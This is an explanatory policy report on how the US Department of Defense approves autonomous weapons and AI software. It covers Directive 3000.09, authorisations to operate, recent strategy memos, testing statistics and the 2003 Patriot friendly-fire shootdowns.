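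None of these criteria sets a numerical threshold. The directive requires a weapon to "minimize" failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The three officials decide what is acceptable. They could reasonably tolerate a higher error rate from a weapon that attacks submarines than from one that attacks vehicles on roads, and a single threshold would prevent that. But without one, a developer can't know in advance what error rate the officials will accept.

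The directive requires new approvals for a weapon that has already passed review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved. This rule covers updates more directly than Article 36 does, although someone still has to decide whether a difference is substantial. Combatant commanders also need senior approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

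The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group does preparatory work for the senior officials. Its members come from the offices of those officials, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer and the director of operational testing, and from several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes outside researchers and contractors. A service can ask the group for advice on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might arise there, but it does not have to.

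In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and their criteria. The waiver clause does not mention the armed services' separate duties to test the weapon and obtain a legal review. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still have undergone both, but the senior officials would not have had to check the results.

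### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that developers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

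This flexibility makes sense because Phalanx would be useless against a salvo of missiles if a person had to approve every target, but a rule loose enough for Phalanx would permit far too much in a city.

It is hard to know when someone has fallen short. Suppose one officer sends the radar-hunting munition to search ten square kilometres of desert for an hour, and another sends one to search an equal area that includes a market town. Both have judged where, when and why to use force. The directive sets no limit on area, duration or the number of civilians nearby beyond which an officer's judgement would be inadequate. Other rules, such as the law of armed conflict and the limits attached to the weapon's approval, might prevent the launch over the town, but the phrase on its own would not.

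Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does not make clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it. The second complaint is only partly right, because three named officials determine whether a weapon's design and training are adequate when it goes to senior review. Decisions about exempt weapons are made in the ordinary purchasing process, where outsiders would struggle to identify who made them.

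Other governments have chosen similarly flexible wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The 42 states that signed a joint statement in September 2025 called for "meaningful human control", The Cove also reports, and Australia was not among them. A commander would need as much further guidance to apply "meaningful" as to apply "appropriate", even though "meaningful" sounds stricter.

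Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select targets themselves.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

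The first version of the directive dates from November 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years later, the Pentagon still said none of its weapons had needed the senior review meant for its most sensitive autonomous weapons.

There may be more than one explanation. The exemptions covered the autonomous weapons that the United States already had, such as Phalanx. More advanced projects were still experiments, which the directive doesn't cover. Programme managers may also have kept a person in charge of selecting targets to avoid a difficult review. If so, the review succeeded only if that person made fewer mistakes than an autonomous weapon would have.

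In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," and added that the details were classified. The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then, but it might only have meant that staff had begun setting up the new arrangements. The department still would not discuss particular weapons and gave no reason.

According to the Congressional Research Service, recent defence laws require the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. The public still does not know how many weapons have entered senior review, how many have passed or whether officials have rejected any.

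There is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other leading general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Critics and defenders

Critics of the directive say it leaves too many ways around the senior review. The most important is probably the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what people intend the weapon to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous because of policy alone. For example, a drone might be able to find and attack tanks without help, but units have instructions to select each target themselves. If jamming cuts the radio link during a battle, changing those instructions would be the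 quickest way to keep the drone useful. The directive forbids the commander to do this without senior approval, but the officials who would have to give it may never have reviewed the drone.

The waiver is a smaller loophole than it looks, because testing and legal review should continue and Congress must now be told about each waiver. Human Rights Watch also objected that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". That objection seems weak for senior review, because the clauses on approval use "must". A more serious problem is that the whole directive is departmental policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or withdraw without a vote in Congress.

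Defenders reply that the directive was never meant as a ban. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, said that it does not prohibit any particular weapon, and described the working group as a clearing house for people who are unsure whether their system needs review. On this view, a developer without a written procedure might avoid autonomy altogether for fear of breaking an unwritten rule, or press on without telling anyone senior. The directive provides that procedure, and rightly requires the developer to show that the weapon works against an enemy who fights back.

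Much of the critics' case can be checked against the text, which does leave a gap over semi-autonomous weapons. The defenders' case depends on how demanding the senior officials are in practice. One documented refusal, or one weapon returned with tighter limits, would be good evidence for it, but the Pentagon has released no such evidence.

### The revision that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and organises the new policy under four headings:

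- **Adoption:** agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available.
- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source technology where they can, from a range of suppliers.
- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must go through rigorous testing. No supplier may be able to switch off or alter a system that forces depend on without the government's approval.
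- **Accountability:** commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for protecting civil liberties, and agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship.

The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI, a training curriculum, a plan for an AI test range and a reserve of experts from outside government. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 in line with the four headings, and required a review every year after that. Pentagon rules had previously required the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years.

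No revised directive had become public by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relaying a *Washington Post* investigation. There is no public sign of one from then to early December either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued a revision without publishing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. If he signed a revision, the law requires him to tell the defence committees what changed and why, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The 2023 version remains the best available guide to the procedure, but it may no longer be in force.

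The memorandum gives few clues about what a revision would contain. Officials could drop one of the two rounds of senior approval as an unnecessary barrier, or keep both and add tests for greater assurance. "Controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, could be especially difficult to address. An operator cannot do either with a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, yet the ability to fight without a link is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons. A revised directive would have to specify whether limits that officers set before launch, such as a time and an area, provide enough control.

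Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter to Hegseth in which he warned that weaker reviews could result in weapons attacking American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US forces. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego argued that this would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He also asked how the new directive would guard against errors by software that only recommends targets.

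Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the directive contained, and he would rather Congress put the central role of human judgement into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, predicted that any policy on AI would be out of date within six months. Yearly reviews would help keep policy current, but a weapon can take several years to develop, so its designers might have to meet criteria that change every year.

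### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a 30 November memo that sets out the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach an initial level of operation by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not act, the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities, according to the memo.

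The planned Autonomous Warfare Command matters for weapons review because it would have "service-like authorities", and the Pentagon intends to discuss acquisition powers with Congress. Under the 2023 directive, the services and a few other organisations develop weapons and submit them for senior review, and combatant commanders use those that pass. One combatant command, US Special Operations Command, already both develops and uses weapons, and the directive names its commander among those who must submit them for review. Autonomous Warfare Command did not exist when the directive was written, but a one-line revision could give it the same duties.

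Combining the two roles could let the people who see a drone fail in battle have it changed within days, without waiting for another organisation. But the same commander would be under pressure to field drones quickly and would also decide whether a change was substantial enough to need a new review. The memo describes the command's mission as rapidly building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. That makes independent checks by the working group and the senior officials more important, though the command is probably less likely to welcome them.

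### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

On the last day of a September 2026 session, American and Russian diplomats pressed for large cuts to a draft text, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by 谭. The cuts removed requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that states take ethics into account, and that a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

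The report compared the deleted passages with parts of Directive 3000.09. The comparison is accurate on reliability and ethics, since the directive requires weapons to function as anticipated and to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles. But it is inaccurate on the review of targets, because the 2023 directive has never required a person to check each target that an autonomous weapon selects. An international rule requiring this would have been stricter than American policy. The cuts are also weak evidence of what a revised directive will contain, because a government may reject an international rule even if it is willing to keep the same rule in its own policy.

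谭 reported that the September talks had no legal force but could lead to a binding treaty if member states agree on one. Governments were due to meet again in Geneva in November to discuss whether to pursue one.

A binding international agreement would probably still leave weapons reviews to each country, as Article 36 does. But it could settle questions that each country now answers alone, such as whether a retrained weapon counts as new, or what evidence a reviewer needs before approving a weapon for use near civilians.

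## Approving software and general-purpose AI models

Software that is not a weapon, such as Maven or GenAI.mil, still needs an authority to operate (ATO), an authorising official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it on a military network. For most AI outside weapons, this is probably the main approval required before use.

### The authority to operate

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each US agency responsible for protecting its systems and data. The government's standards agency, NIST, turned that duty into a series of steps called the Risk Management Framework. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary programme manager who takes a swarm of commercial drones through these steps.

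The manager first has to find an authorising official, usually a general or a civilian of similar rank, whose powers cover the system. The team then rates the sensitivity of the data and chooses security controls from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military systems, including encryption, firewalls and rules on who may log in. Contractors put the controls in place and write up the evidence, and an assessor checks it. The authorising official then either accepts the remaining risk and grants an authorisation to operate (ATO), or refuses. Outside firms may do the assessment, but only a government official may sign the ATO, which can last up to three years.

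Carroll found no consistent government figures on how long approval takes. A cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects found that some lasted as long as 36 months, and that more than half lost time waiting for login credentials or access to an internal website. Carroll attributes part of the delay to incentives, because a breach can damage the official who signed the approval, but nobody holds officials to account for the harm caused by waiting. One official with only a handful of staff may also be responsible for hundreds of systems.

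The Department of War (2025) has since announced a faster model, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as a replacement for the framework. An official chart, DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches its five phases to the framework's old steps, which still include authorisation. Almost a year after the announcement, Carroll still described the ATO as a major operational impediment.

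### Security and accuracy

An authorization to operate (ATO) is based on three objectives: keeping data confidential, protecting its integrity and keeping the system available. Integrity here means that nobody has tampered with the data or the software. A language model can meet all three and still give an intelligence officer a false summary.

The Pentagon's guide to authorising AI (DoD, 2025) states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance figures should inform their decisions. It refers readers to a separate Responsible AI Toolkit for performance standards. Under the guide, the computers and software that host an AI model need an authorisation to operate (ATO), but the model does not need its own. The model goes through a lighter security assessment, and staff add the findings to the host system's file, along with the model's source, training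 background and test results.

An ATO doesn't guarantee that anyone has judged whether a model interprets intelligence reports correctly. It makes sense not to ask a cybersecurity official to judge this, but then someone else must. Carroll doubts that the ATO process works well even for security, because few assessors know how AI models work. In her scenario, the engineers and the assessor spend weeks trying to understand each other, partly because some of the documents he wants cannot exist for an AI model. She calls the usual outcome "compliance theater", in which staff complete a checklist without identifying or understanding the risks.

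### Reusing an approval

An ATO covers a system that particular people use for a particular mission, so it does not automatically carry over to another service or network. Under reciprocity, a second official can accept the first official's evidence instead of repeating the work. Carroll's drone programme wins Air Force approval, but the Army's official dislikes the formatting of the evidence, values different controls and prefers another method of assessment, so the manager starts a new file. If the drones also handle highly classified intelligence, the intelligence agencies must give a separate approval.

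The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and their requirements differ. Some programme teams therefore look for whichever official seems least strict. Carroll proposes that one valid authorisation to operate (ATO) should normally be enough for the whole department, except for systems such as nuclear command and control. Useful software would then spread faster, along with any flaw that the first official missed. A single ATO would also not show whether a model that works in an Air Force supply office can interpret Army intelligence reports.

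### The 2024 framework and its revocation

From October 2024 until June 2026, US policy also regulated the purposes for which agencies used AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI in national security systems and left weapons to Directive 3000.09. It prohibited several uses, including these:

- estimating civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimate
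- removing a person from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
- circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning readers

Other uses counted as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The list of examples included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and tracking people for military action using biometrics alone. It did not include software that recommends targets, but the general definition probably covered it.

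Before putting AI to a high-impact use, an agency had to set out the purpose, benefits and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to test the system in a realistic setting and train operators, including in how to avoid relying on it too much. Where feasible, reviewers who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it for its planned use.

These duties applied to each use of a system, so an office that moved a chatbot from supply reports to lists of suspected terrorists would have had to assess it again. But agencies classified their own uses and the reviewers could come from the same agency, which made the framework less strict than it sounds. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive any required practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to give written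 reasons and report the waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

In June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded the policy behind the framework, along with "associated guidance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objected that the new memorandum contained no comparable list of prohibited uses or minimum checks. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observed that the memorandum kept the language on human accountability but dropped the layers of review before deployment.

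EPIC is right about the text, but does not mention that the memorandum ordered a replacement for the old policy. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had until 3 September to issue a new policy governing AI in these systems. It must be consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies, which still require testing and impact assessments for high-impact AI, so it could restore much of the old one. It is unclear whether officials have issued the new policy.

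### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon changed course on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. The memo requires the department to eliminate "blockers" in authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing, certification and contracting.

To remove them, it created a monthly Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering. The board can waive any non-statutory requirement, meaning one set by the department's own policy rather than by Congress. It cannot waive the legal duty to protect information systems, but much of the detail about how to protect them is policy. The memo lists no exceptions, so the power might extend to Directive 3000.09, although that directive has its own waiver procedure. Unlike the 2024 framework, the memo does not require the board to publish its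 waivers, limit their length or give written reasons. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, predicts that the board will shorten the time for testing and authorisation.

Carroll notes that the Pentagon separates cybersecurity from acquisition so that schedules do not override security. That separation is weaker now that the under secretary's office has the job of accelerating AI, the power to waive rules and, under Feinberg's March memo, the authority to accept Maven's security risk.

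The strategy also requires the chief digital and AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and makes a supplier's ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion in future purchases. The target would be unrealistic if every model needed its own ATO, but staff can add a model to a system that already has one. A month still leaves little time to find out how a new model performs on military tasks.

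"Responsible AI" previously referred to the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and the checks that put them into practice. The strategy redefines the phrase under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It bars models with ideological "tuning", rejects suppliers' limits on lawful military uses and orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A model that passes a test of political neutrality could still make factual errors, such as confusing two villages with similar names.

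Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's strategy never mentions ethical use. The strategy does not withdraw the 2020 principles, but it orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with it. That leaves the status of the Responsible AI Toolkit unclear, even though the 2025 authorisation guide relies on the toolkit for everything to do with performance.

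### The argument over speed

The strategy presents military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It argues that soldiers should not have to work with models that are months or years old, and that small teams learn fastest by giving tools to operators and acting on their feedback within days. It therefore concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated obstacles to authorisation and testing as "operational risks".

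Carroll provides the most serious evidence for this view. A former intelligence officer told her they believed "a bunch of civilians had died" because of software, while fixes for known problems waited for an ATO. This is one person's recollection, with too little detail to check. But the danger is plausible, since any delay in approving a fix leaves the faulty version in use.

The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises the strategy for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off. It argues that the board's waiver power makes governance negotiable, when it had been a baseline that every system must meet. It also criticises the strategy for making "model objectivity" a leading purchasing criterion without defining it.

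The strategy's supporters have the better argument on paperwork, but its critics have the better one on testing. Carroll concludes that first-time applicants lose a disproportionate share of their time in the first half of the process, looking for the right official and trying to learn what that person wants. The Pentagon could publish those requirements without making any system less safe. The intelligence officer's story supports quick approval of repairs more than quick approval of new models, whose faults nobody yet knows. Carroll also rejects an earlier proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to let software run before anyone has assessed it, because fining a supplier cannot undo a leak of sensitive data.

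### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, is intended for all personnel, at every level of classification. It had attracted more than 800,000 users about a month after its launch, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The Pentagon clears such services by "impact level", which depends on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. GenAI.mil's level covers sensitive unclassified information. When Hegseth announced in January that Pentagon networks would offer Grok, Defense One pointed to the chatbot's record of partisan and Nazi output. The impact level measures how well a service protects data, not what people ask it or how well the model answers, so a model with that record could still qualify.

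Details of targets are usually classified, so secrecy rules keep most targeting questions off the unclassified portal. The rules exist to prevent leaks, but they also keep the portal's models away from decisions about whom to attack. That unintended barrier will disappear as the department puts similar models on secret networks.

### The September 2026 software instruction

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, comes closest to requiring a check that AI is good enough for its task. Most of its section on AI concerns programmers who use AI to write code. Developers remain accountable for that code and must treat it as "unverified input". A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that staff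 also may not enter non-public code or documents into outside AI services the department has not approved.

One paragraph goes further, requiring the organisation responsible for each "AI-enabled capability" to identify the risks of the particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them afterwards. An office that wanted software to pick out possible targets would have to define what counts as good performance at that task, which an ATO does not require.

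The instruction does not define "AI-enabled capability", so it is unclear whether a chatbot such as GenAI.mil counts as one capability or several. If it is one, good results on routine office work might satisfy the instruction. If each serious use is a separate capability, someone has to notice when a new one begins. The organisation also sets its own benchmarks and decides whether the results are satisfactory. It can apply for an exception, and because the instruction is policy, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it. The instruction requires a record of model versions only for models that help to write or test software, which excludes a model that answers an officer's questions about a village.

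### What triggers a new approval

| Change | Does it need a new approval? |
|---|---|
| The same model moves to another network | The host system there needs an ATO. If it already has one, staff can usually add the model after a security assessment |
| A new version replaces the old one on the same system | Usually not. The authorising official decides whether the security risk has changed enough |
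| The same people ask the same model a new kind of question | There is no clear trigger, though the September instruction may require new benchmarks |
| The model becomes part of an autonomous weapon | Yes, under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, unless the weapon is exempt from senior review |

Suppose an intelligence officer on a secret network has permission to use a language model to shorten reports. She gives it thirty reports and asks which building a militia leader is most likely to be using. Her account, the network and the classification of the data haven't changed, so the authorising official gets no alert. In principle an ATO covers a particular mission, but the officer may not think of her question as a new mission. The system's security file probably doesn't show how often the model picks the right building. The 2024 framework would have required her agency to review this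 use, although busy staff could have missed it then too.

Another problem is that the rules do not clearly say which updates need new approval. According to the DoD guide, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, but a change in the system's "risk posture" should. Because that phrase refers to cybersecurity, a new version that is equally secure but more likely to guess might not count. Carroll adds that the general rules for software require a fresh look at "significant" changes without defining them precisely. A manager can release an update and hope that nobody objects, or leave operators without a repair for months. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from making unapproved changes only if those changes "materially modify" a system, and it does not define "materially" or require a new test each time.

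An updated AI model still needs a new review even if its average score improves. Suppose staff test the old and new versions on 200 past reports, and the old version gets 180 right while the new one gets 190. The new version could still fail on eight reports that the old one handled correctly. An analyst who had learned to check for the old version's usual mistakes would have no reason to look for those eight.

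## Testing, and how far results carry to a new setting

A trial on 200 old intelligence reports shows how often a model was right about those reports, but a commander needs to know how often it will be right next month, perhaps in another country, about an enemy who has changed his habits. Testers can make trial results a better guide to future accuracy, but they can rarely remove the uncertainty.

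### Developmental, operational and in-service tests

Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while engineers are still building it. For recognition software, engineers hold some images back from training, run the software on them and count the errors. This costs little, so they can use a hundred thousand images, add fog or tilt the camera, and learn which changes cause the most errors. The quality of the results depends on the collection of images. If it has no pictures of a lorry with a satellite dish on its roof, the engineers will not learn how the software treats one.

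In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the system in conditions meant to resemble combat, ideally against people who play the enemy and try to jam or fool it. The testers want to know whether a unit can do its job with the system, which depends partly on how people behave when using it. Analysts might stop checking alerts after a quiet hour, for instance. Field trials are expensive, though, and a few weeks may yield only a few dozen engagements, too few to measure how often a rare error occurs.

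Once units have the system, staff can monitor how it performs against the real enemy and in real traffic but, unlike testers on a range, they don't know where every target is. They can identify a false alert by checking it, but may never learn about a vehicle the software missed. Analysts can partly solve this by searching a random sample of the footage that produced no alerts. A unit can also run new software in the background for a few weeks and compare its labels with the analysts' before anybody acts on the software's labels.

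### Why the mix of targets matters

Suppose a detector, like the recognition tool in the planning example, finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. Testers measure those rates on a range with 500 vehicles of each type. The detector flags 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 98% of its alerts are right, and soldiers who watch the trial learn that an alert nearly always means a military vehicle. The unit then deploys to a district where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military. For every 1,000 vehicles there, the detector flags an average of 9.5 military vehicles and 19.8 civilian ones, so about 32% of its alerts are right.

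| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |

If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of alerts that are right is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). Put in terms of odds, an alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5. On the range, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 47.5 to 1. In the district, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to only about 1 to 2. The detector's alerts are right half the time when roughly one vehicle in 50 is military.

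A test report needs to give both error rates because a single accuracy figure hides them. In the district, the detector labels 98% of vehicles correctly, but a program that called every vehicle civilian would be 99% accurate and would never identify a military one.

To make 98% of alerts in the district correct, the developer would have to cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged from 2% to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Checking that the developer had done so would also be a large job.

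### How many clean trials are enough

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can set this expression equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

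Sixty clean trials support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that a system fails less than once in 20 attempts. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. The improved detector would have to check about 15,000 civilian vehicles in a row without flagging any.

The trials also have to be independent and take place in the same conditions as the operation. Three thousand frames of one truck driving past a camera are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Clean trials in the desert don't count towards a claim about towns, so a tester who wanted the same assurance for both would need 3,000 in each. Strictly, testers have to start again from zero when the software is retrained. Engineers can rely partly on the old results if they have good reason to think the change was small, but they have to judge that themselves, because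 the rule of three doesn't measure how much the software has changed.

No army will fire 3,000 expensive munitions to answer such a question. Testers run most trials in simulation and use a few live firings to check that the simulation matches reality. Small tests are still worth running, because a developer who sees a weapon fail on its fifth firing has learned something important at low cost. But five firings without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% (by the exact formula, since the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials).

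### When the error rates change too

So far the detector's 95% and 2% have stayed the same in every setting. Real software often performs worse in a new one. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images from a sensor viewing it at an angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor that looked almost straight down, the program was right only about 25% of the time, while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. An operator could not have used the confidence figure as a warning, because it was high even though most of the program's answers were wrong.

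An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody tested. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a trial by DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, in which Marines walked around for several days while engineers trained a camera system to detect people. The Marines then had to reach the camera without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight who tried. Software has improved since both of these trials, and a current system would probably notice people moving under a box. But an opponent could still do what the Marines did and try whatever the engineers had left out.

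Language models are harder to test in this respect than image-recognition systems, because testers cannot list all the relevant conditions, as they can with viewing angle, weather and type of camera. Any change in the text might affect the output, as it did when researchers relabelled a nuclear decision as an academic game. Staff can reduce the risk of a misleading result by testing a model on the material it will receive in use, including misspellings, missing pages and enemy propaganda.

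### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that combines radar, software and guided missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Its software did not use modern machine learning, but it classified objects in the air and recommended or began attacks on them. Investigators examined the shootdowns in unusual detail.

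*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says the Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it mainly against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reported that Patriot had the same job in 2003 and that its units had no general air-defence role. They could still defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Crews ran the system largely on automatic, and the Army had trained them to trust the software. A battery under heavy missile attack would need to work that way, because people could not assess each missile in time.

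Iraq did not launch a heavy missile attack. In 30 days Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. Patriot did well against the missiles, which was the job it had been prepared for. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

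Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on board. On 2 April, another battery's software misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two Patriot missiles brought it down and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site, but nobody was hurt.

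A British board of inquiry attributed the loss of the Tornado to several factors. The Ministry of Defence's summary lists the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's isolation among them. The criteria were very broad and, according to The Cove, covered missiles from around the world. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered a coded radio query to show that the aircraft was friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the likely cause was a loss of power, though the equipment seemed normal to the aircrew.

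The battery had little chance of getting a second opinion. FlightGlobal reported that part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf and that its operators were newly trained. It isn't clear how long they had to decide. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, while Hawley puts the time for a decision at under ten seconds.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded that the crew that shot down the jet had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, following the rules more closely would not have prevented the shootdown.

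In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, said there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. Later inquiries weaken this criticism because they found that the crews' screens showed missiles. But most anti-radiation missiles are launched from aircraft, so the grounding of Iraq's air force should have made it less believable that the first battery's target was one. The software did not account for this, and the crew's procedures apparently did not require them to.

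US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley calls the resulting error rate of 18% unacceptable. Yet Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition sorties. The share of wrong engagements was high despite this low rate per flight because there were so few enemy missiles. Under the rule of three, testers would have needed about 60,000 error-free flights to show in advance that the rate was below one in 20,000. That is more flights than coalition aircraft made in the whole campaign.

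Even without that many flights, a series of operational tests before the war had found the underlying fault, which was that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified objects it detected. Hawley found that developers never fully corrected this, and that the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. Similarly, the Defense Science Board was puzzled that the transponder system's poor performance in many exercises had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

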